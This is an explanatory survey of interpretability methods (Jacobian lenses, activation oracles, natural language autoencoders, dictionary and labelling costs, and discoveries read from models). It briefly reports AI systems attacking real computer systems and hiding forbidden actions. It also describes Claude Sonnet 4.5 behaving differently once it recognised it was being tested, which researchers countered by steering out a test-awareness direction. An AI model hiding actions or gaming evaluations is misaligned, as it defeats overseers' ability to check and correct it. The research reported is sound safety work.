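$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

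where h is an activation, and the average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The norm step rescales the numbers and the softmax turns them into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. In any single text, the effect of an activation depends on what the model is doing at the time. Averaging over many texts keeps only the general tendency.

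A simpler approach would be to fit a regression that predicts the final activations from the earlier ones. The researchers found that this kind of lens tends to show the answer before the model has worked it out. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, attributes this to the regression picking up everything that usually goes with a concept, including things the model works out later. The Jacobian mostly shows what is already there, because a very small change to an activation sets off little further processing.

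In one test, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model works out the animal first, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

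The lens can also reveal things nobody was looking for. The outside reviewer and two colleagues built one for Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model whose vocabulary has single tokens for some whole phrases. Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" kept appearing on ambiguous text, such as the end of a line that might be from a poem. Words such as "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. Suppressing the tokens made the model worse at identifying the kind of text. The reviewer calls this preliminary, but most people would not have thought to train a probe that detects when a model is identifying a genre.

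The lens misses a lot. It can name only concepts that have a single token, and its list doesn't show how they are related. A few lens directions never accounted for more than about 10% of the variation in an activation. The lens can also miss knowledge that a model uses in routine prediction until somebody asks for it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text of a fixed width, numbers for the line length didn't appear in the lens, and replacing lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties didn't change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

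The results also vary between models. The reviewer's group reproduced the main findings on Qwen, but *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Those models are far smaller than Claude, so this result may have more to do with GPT-2 than with the method. The reviewer considers the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less so for confirming them. A test that a reader described in a comment on the review supports this. A lens scored 0.746 at detecting when a model had silently followed a hint, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word frequencies. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

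Two changes have since made the lens more reliable. The first improves its output at early layers, which was mostly noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* suggests that errors build up as the calculation works backwards through the network, and reduces them by treating some nonlinear steps as constants. Given the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the new lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the original didn't show it until layer 14. The change helped in larger models but not in the smallest ones tested.

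Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a second improvement, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026. The original lens gives every position in the text equal weight, although some positions add mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines these using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. It also uses the earlier correction for the backward calculation and filters out meaningless tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can directly replace the original. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version.

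### Asking a second model

A list of words still leaves the user to work out how they fit together. Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question about an activation. The prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, along with some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, they add one of the studied model's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

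$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The scaling gives v the same size as h, so the oracle can accept activations from different sources.

The oracle starts as a copy of the studied model, and it learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- It answers questions about the instructions that a chatbot was following, such as its tone or the role it was playing.
- It answers yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, for example about whether a statement is true.
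- It predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations in the text, which needs no labels.

In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used an oracle on 20 models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the models' internals. The word was not in the text the models were processing, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from models with secrets, so it was recovering something the models had learned in training.

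An oracle's answers can also be made up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one why a model had given a particular answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks. The oracle's answer was that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with the request. The researchers suspect that asking a question makes this problem worse, because the question gives the oracle something to base a plausible answer on.

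Even a correct answer may not come from anything the studied model has worked out, because an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this problem text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They therefore made training questions that are hard to answer this way. Another language model split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be difficult to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the old questions with these raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

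They also found that asking the same question several times is a simple check for invented answers. On a version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers that at least 80% of the attempts agreed on, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases still had an answer. This check can't catch mistakes that the oracle makes consistently.

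### Descriptions without a question

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't need a question. They work like a sparse autoencoder with text in place of the codes. One language model, the verbaliser V, writes a short description z of an activation h. A second, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

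$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(h).$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Both start as copies of the studied model, but an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so the researchers first trained both on text summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. The descriptions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations after this stage, and 60% to 80% after full training.

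One early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it persistently represented the user's first language as Russian well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. It is hard to think of a question for an oracle that would have led them to these examples. The descriptions also gave the first sign that the model had calculated 491 itself, which the attribution graph then confirmed.

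The researchers can test a description by editing it and checking whether the model's output changes. When Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Then they added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". They also checked for a hidden code between the two networks by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French. The reconstructions were only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

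Many of the claims are false, though. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They gave each description to another language model and asked it to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options. They also checked each claim in the description against the text.

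| Model described | Correct continuation chosen | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that the text was about to give someone's real name, but the names it offered included Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. These names are wrong, but the percentages in the last column probably make the descriptions look somewhat worse than they are, because a claim that correctly reports something the model inferred also counts as unsupported if the text doesn't state it.

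Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective allows this. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is true. If the verbaliser always wrote "Kristopher Ellis" when a text was about to reveal a real name, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild the activation from that false name. The tests with paraphrases make a secret code unlikely, but they don't show that the descriptions are true, since a false claim stays false when paraphrased.

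The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "it is horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities. But the reconstructor has to give a single answer, and the average of left and right is zero, so its expected error is the same as with no description at all. In general, for activations and guesses of length one, the lowest possible expected error is

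$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|,$$

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit description z. Any information that leaves this average unchanged earns nothing. Lek and colleagues therefore gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well, and rewarded descriptions that helped it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", knowing that the answer is horizontal now helps. With this change, the descriptions remained useful, and false claims increased less during training.

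It isn't clear whether ordinary training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat, but in the three models that Lek and colleagues retrained, it rose as reconstruction improved. Both groups found that the descriptions became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a description's general theme more than its details, and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because these are more often true. Deleting a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

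Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions reveal things that a model has worked out but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group, native language or historical period of the writers of various texts. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This is close to what microscope AI needs, since nobody had trained the autoencoder to look for these properties. However, the researchers still had to ask about them, and they already knew the right answers.

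Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the false claims by having another language model reward true statements and penalise false ones. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they used it only for the last 50 steps, which made the claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere. Without this reward, longer training kept improving the reconstructions but made the descriptions less useful for identifying when a book was written. They suggest that training may replace information people would find useful with details that do more to rebuild the activation.

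## What does it cost to read a model, and how does the cost change with better tools?

Most of the added cost is in reading the model. Open models such as Gemma and Qwen are already trained, so reading them adds no training cost. The researchers who studied fonts, chess and Othello had to train their own models, but those models were small.

If people get n findings out of one model, the average cost of a finding is

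$$c = \frac{T + R}{n} + I + V,$$

where T is whatever they spent on training, R is the cost of recovery tools that cover the whole model, and I and V are the average costs of interpreting and validating one finding. A large R is affordable if many people share the tools. Sharing does less to reduce I and V, because each new finding needs new thought and a new check.

### Building a dictionary

In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for recovering what its Gemma 2 language models had learned. Together they contain over 30 million features. Training them took about 15% as much computation as training the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and the team saved about 22 petabytes of activations to disk.

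Activations take up far more space than text. If a layer has 4,000 activations per token, stored at two bytes each, they take up 8 kilobytes for a token that takes about four bytes as text. Saving that layer's activations for four billion tokens would take 32 terabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the text, and researchers usually want many layers.

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, is a set of tools for reading the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. To make it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, over 20 times the roughly 45 billion in the Gemma 3 models combined. Few research groups could pay for this, but Google DeepMind gives the tools away. Someone has to pay again for each new model, though, because a dictionary trained on one model's activations generally doesn't fit another's.

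### The price of a label

The features in a dictionary still need labels, which people can write. For *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) paid about 440 people $2.95 each to spend 10 to 13 minutes looking at features from vision models. They collected more than 15,000 answers, at about 9 cents each. They wanted roughly three written descriptions of each feature, to see whether people agreed, which comes to about 26 cents per feature. At that rate, describing all 30 million features in Gemma Scope would cost about $8 million.

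Language models now do most of this work. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the basic method in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023):

1. Collect passages in which a neuron is most active, and mark how active it is on each token.
2. Give these to a language model, which writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give only the description to a language model, which guesses the neuron's activation on each token of some other passages.
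4. Score the description by the correlation between the guesses and the true activations.

The third step, called simulation, is expensive because it needs a guess for every token. Later methods use cheaper tests. In detection, a judge model reads the description and a mixture of passages, and picks the passages that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens highlighted, and decides whether the feature is really active on those tokens. The usual score combines precision p, the share of the judge's picks that are right, with recall r, the share of the right answers that it picks:

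$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}.$$

Suppose a feature is active only on informal French, but its label is "French text". The judge is given 40 French passages, 10 of them informal, and picks all 40. Recall is 1 but precision is 0.25, so the score is 0.4. The test therefore penalises labels that are too broad, provided the passages include some formal French. If the other passages were all in English, the same label would score 1.

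*Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2024 paper from the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000 with Claude.

| Who writes the description | Cost per feature |
|---|---|
| Three paid participants (pay only) | about 26 cents |
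| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earlier methods | about 13 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EleutherAI's method | about 0.6 cents |
| Llama 3.1, EleutherAI's method | about 0.09 cents |

The comparison with the participants is rough because they described images rather than text. The comparison between 13 cents and less than one cent is more reliable because both figures are for the same model and features.

A label that costs little to produce can still be wrong. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that tests and revises its labels. For each candidate description, an AI agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs them through the model, scores the description on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and writes a new description that addresses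 the weakest scores. One feature of a Gemma 2 model was first labeled as "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that it responded to informal French. For another feature, the agent never settled on one description because coding and medical research fitted about equally well, so it flagged the feature as having several meanings.

After up to four revisions, a revised description scored best for 83% of features when Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the descriptions, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But if the original and four revisions were all equally good, a revision would still score best 80% of the time, so the French example is better evidence that testing helps. Revising also requires more testing, because five descriptions with 24 prompts each take 120 test prompts for a single feature.

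### Are neurons readable without a dictionary?

Researchers build dictionaries because they believe that neurons are too tangled to read directly. If they are wrong, much of the work of recovery is unnecessary. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, whom Olah credits with the term "microscope AI", argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) that neurons are not too tangled to read directly. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

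InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, provided some of the best-known evidence for superposition. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape common to both. When Cammarata and others first studied the network's last layer, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. After ordinary improvements to the network's architecture that kept its size and training data the same, Cammarata could easily interpret 99% to 100% of them.

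The essay makes a similar claim about language models. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, the OpenAI project that introduced automated labelling found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic researchers scored neurons out of 14 in a small one-layer model, and the median score was 0.

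Cammarata thinks that when a neuron seems to have several unrelated jobs, it usually has one job that has spread to related cases. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" later came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata watched the neuron change during training and saw the intermediate step occur. This partly answers the worry that someone with enough imagination could connect almost any two uses after the fact. But Cammarata also accepts that the 90% depends on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored, and on what counts as one thing.

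In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model contains many small blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 2.9%.

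They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from the description alone. Substituting these for the real ones undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
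- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the weakest of these results because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to, so even a vague description could tell the two apart. For example, one neuron the researchers describe responds to Colorado, and the label "places in the western United States" would probably separate its passages from random text almost as accurately as "Colorado" would. The simulation is a harder test because it uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. It covers only strong activations, but according to the researchers, those have most of the effect on the rest of the network.

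A 2.9% rise in loss is also hard to interpret because it is an average over ordinary text, most of which is about familiar things. If the weak activations matter mainly for rare subjects, removing them would barely change the average but would destroy some of what a person would most like to learn from the model.

### Fewer in proportion, but more in total

The 2.9% result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit, rather than fixing the share of neurons and measuring the loss. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every token passes through all the neurons.

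In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Within Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
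| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The time it takes to read a model depends more on the number of neurons involved than on their share of the total. At ten seconds per neuron, reading the 286,000 neurons involved in one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would take about 800 hours. That is a worst case, since it covers everything that goes into the prediction. A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful to the model.

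The group also found reasons to think that the original figure was too favorable. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched, and that expert processes every token. When its neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or needs 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't yet tried this comparison on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

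testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different objection, which is that such results depend on the test texts. A good explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, and should at least be more informative than reading the prompt. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. For microscope AI the last of these seems the most relevant, because a researcher who is looking for something new will often be reading the model on data for which nobody has checked the labels.

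Other researchers doubted that readable neurons would change much. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review's reporting, quotes three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals.

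Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are probably so far apart because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that have a recognisable job. Someone could label every neuron in a model and still not know how 286,000 of them combine to produce a prediction. At EleutherAI's prices, labelling all of the roughly 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model would cost only about $1,200 to $7,500. But those neurons form almost 900 billion pairs. Most pairs presumably have a negligible effect, but someone has to find out which ones don't. Cammarata agrees that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

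If Cammarata is broadly right, the saving is mostly in R, because nobody would need to train a second network on petabytes of activations. The saving would be large for anyone whose model has no public dictionary. Goodfire has a commercial interest in his being right. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying the company or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

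### Will better models be easier to read?

According to Hubinger's 2019 account of Olah's views, Olah expected models to get harder to read, then easier, then harder again as they become more capable. Very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they have only confused versions of useful concepts. As models approach human ability, their concepts would become crisper and more like people's, which would make them easier to read again. Beyond human ability, the concepts would become increasingly alien and harder to read.

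In one test of the middle of this curve, Colin and colleagues compared six vision models. Two were trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models trained in other ways, such as by matching pictures to captions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and showed people its features. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, with heat maps of where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it. The participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words.

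On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the foundation models scored between 71 and 80, while the labelled-image model of the same size scored 86. Written descriptions of the foundation models' features were also less plausible and agreed less with each other. Across the six models, how easily people could interpret the features had no clear relation to performance on any of the benchmarks.

This counts against a simple reading of Olah's forecast, in which greater ability brings clearer concepts, but it isn't a strong test. Six models are too few to trace a curve that falls, rises and falls again, and all six are good at recognising objects, so they may sit close together on it. Interpretability did correlate with whether a feature was active in a small part of the image, and with whether the model grouped things into the same broad categories as people do. The training method affects both,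 so developers may be able to make models easier to read without waiting for them to become more capable.

The experiment also shows that people can misjudge their own understanding. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last on both the clicking task and agreement between descriptions. The method of measurement can also give misleading results. Earlier studies asked people to choose which of two images activates a feature. When Colin and colleagues replaced the informative example images with nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, apparently by elimination. Correcting for this reversed the two models' ranking on ease of interpretation.

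Cammarata's experiments suggest that the dip in the middle of Olah's curve may not be inevitable. Versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly legible. The smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but these concepts were no more confused. On this account, the mess in the original network came from its architecture, and weak tools made it look worse.

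There is less evidence about the cost of reading models whose concepts go beyond human ones. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions in physics fairly soon that physicists can't understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim at Google DeepMind has tried to teach a model's concepts to chess grandmasters by having them solve puzzles chosen for that purpose. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, though it is hard to say how fully they understood the concepts. If concepts beyond human ones have to be taught this way, interpretation will take experts' time even when labels cost almost nothing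 to produce.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both once aimed to explain networks completely, but have since moved away from that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) gives Google DeepMind's reasons. The team was disappointed with progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including its own. Dictionaries still failed to reproduce part of every activation, and this error showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated, which hid what the first part had been doing. Models had also begun to work through long chains of steps with outside tools, so there was much more to explain.

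The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows how hard it is to know what a given amount of effort has achieved. They spent much of 2024 on them, and judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features. The error fell, but nobody could say how small it needed to be, or what a somewhat smaller error would let people do. They learned more when they tried to use the autoencoders for specific tasks. They concluded that autoencoders are good at finding things nobody expected, but that a researcher who already knows what to study does better to build a dataset for it. They now start with the simplest method and add complexity only when it fails. They still regard complete reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work.

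Anthropic's change is more recent. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a long-term agenda of breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what a model is doing. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this.

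Anthropic's reasons are mostly about the urgency of safety work, not the effort a complete explanation would take. Someone who wants to learn about proteins or chess from a model isn't under the same time pressure, but depends on tools that these laboratories build, and can probably expect fewer attempts at complete maps and more methods for answering one question. Researchers elsewhere are still pursuing complete explanations. *Reverse engineering*, a page in the online survey *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), estimates that 100 to 200 people work on this full-time. The survey estimates that 30 to 60 people work on the pragmatic approach.

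*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how the new approach measures progress. Methods that look inside a model require extra resources, yet they are compared on practical tasks with methods that don't look inside. The research that survives is then whatever performs best on those tasks, which may not be what produces understanding. This is a fair worry for microscope AI, where understanding is the goal. But reconstruction error wasn't necessarily a better measure, since researchers can also test understanding on a task, such as predicting what the model will do next.

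### Reading only one part

Nanda, Engels and colleagues give an example of how little a targeted reading can cost. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers wanted to suppress that recognition. The method that worked best was to take two contrasting prompts and subtract one set of activations from the other:

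$$v = a(\text{prompt that suggests a test}) - a(\text{prompt that doesn't}).$$

Subtracting the direction v from the model's activations during the tests raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8%. The researchers found the direction using one pair of prompts, though their understanding of the model was very incomplete.

A probe needs more data but still takes little computation. Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the world used 39,585 place names. Even at ten tokens a name, that is only about 400,000 tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. Running a model on a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so recording the activations took roughly one fifteen-millionth of the computation used in training. Gemma Scope took about 15% of the computation used to train one of the models it covers.

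Answering a single question about a model takes less work than reading all of it because nearly everything else can be left unexplained. Someone fitting a probe for latitude doesn't need labels for the model's other features or an account of how it computes latitude. The amount of work depends on the question rather than the size of the network, except that a larger model takes more compute to run. A complete reading has to cover every feature and every interaction that matters, including those nobody will ever ask about.

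But a targeted reading requires knowing where to look, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando think has become a central bottleneck, because even a precise description is of little use if nobody finds the relevant feature. Part of their system searches for features related to a broad topic that the user names, such as Spanish or harmful content. It collects prompts about the topic and others for comparison, then runs a statistical test on every feature in a dictionary to find those that are more active on one group. A language model screens these candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them. The user has to supply a topic but not a hypothesis about what the model represents. Someone still has to train the dictionary first, unless neurons turn out to be good enough to search instead.

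## What has been learned from models of text, games and mathematics?

Most of the readings described so far recovered things people already knew, such as where cities are or which discs are on an Othello board. A few projects have produced results that were new to experts, about compounds, knots, chess positions and the wording of headlines. In each project, researchers trained a model, extracted a result from it and tried to check it. The projects differ a lot in how much of the discovery came from the model's representation and how much from the people and data around it.

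### Compounds that no abstract had called thermoelectric

Thermoelectric materials turn differences in temperature into electricity. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues searched for new ones in the wording of old research papers. They collected about 3.3 million abstracts from 1922 to 2018 and kept the 1.5 million that a classifier judged to be about inorganic materials. They standardised the chemical formulas, so that NiFe and Fe50Ni50 counted as the same word, but did not tell the model what any formula meant.

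Their model was Word2vec, a very small network that learns static word vectors like those in Barenholtz's test of place names. It reads one word w at a time and predicts the words c within eight places of it. Every word has two lists of 200 numbers, v for when the model reads the word and u for when it predicts the word:

$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(u_{c'} \cdot v_w)}.$$

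To reduce computation, training replaces the sum over the whole vocabulary with a comparison against 15 random words. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The five materials with vectors closest to that of LiCoO₂, a common battery cathode, were all cathodes for the same kind of battery.

To find candidates, the researchers scaled the vectors to the same length and ranked compounds by the product of each compound's u with the v of "thermoelectric". This product is close to the model's estimate of how likely the compound is to appear near that word. They kept only compounds that had never shared an abstract with "thermoelectric" or a related term. They could also see which words connected a compound to the prediction. For CsAgGa₂Se₄, these included "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "photovoltaic applications", which are often associated with known thermoelectrics.

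For the main test, the researchers trained 18 more models, each on abstracts from before a different cutoff year between 2001 and 2018, and checked each model's top 50 predictions against later literature. On average, the share of predicted compounds that other scientists studied as thermoelectrics within five years was eight times the share for random unstudied materials. The ratio fell to three when the random materials were limited to those with a band gap, which most good thermoelectrics need. One of the top five predictions from abstracts before 2009 was CuGaTe₂, which was first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and by 2019 was among the best thermoelectrics known. Two of the others were first reported after eight or nine years, and nobody had yet studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements.

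This test shows what scientists went on to study, which isn't quite the same as what works. Chemists choose new materials partly because they resemble known ones, and the word vectors record the same resemblances, so the model may partly have been forecasting chemists' choices. A comparison with physics calculations helps here. The power factor measures part of a thermoelectric's performance, and its calculated value averaged 40.8 for the top ten predictions, compared with 11.5 for all 7,663 candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. But the calculations are an imperfect standard. For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the word vectors ranked the power factors better than the calculations did, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.31. (The abstracts presumably already discussed many of those 83 as thermoelectrics, which would have helped the vectors.)

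The representation deserves much of the credit, because it combined hints from many abstracts into a link that none of them stated. But the new knowledge still came from laboratories, and the 2012 result on CuGaTe₂ predates the model. It was also hard to tell which predictions were new. Tshitoyan and colleagues searched the literature by hand for their first 150 predictions from the full collection and found that 48 had already been studied in papers outside that collection. This is good evidence that the ranking works, but it also means that about a third of those predictions weren't new.

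Recovery took very little computation, just one multiplication of vectors per compound. The same vectors also served for three other applications, including solar cells, with only the target word changed. The choice of text mattered more than the amount. Vectors trained on all of Wikipedia, about ten times as much text, did substantially worse on analogies from materials science.

The October 2026 review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* still calls this the "defining demonstration" that such vectors can reveal unstated links between materials and properties. It mentions a similar model trained on half a million papers about polymers, and notes that static vectors ignore context. Tshitoyan and colleagues had already pointed out that their vectors can't represent negation. They suspected that training on abstracts had limited the problem, because abstracts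 mostly report positive results.

### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends or stretches the loop. Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot, while others, such as a whole number called the signature, come from a very different part of mathematics. Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected that the two kinds were related (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021).

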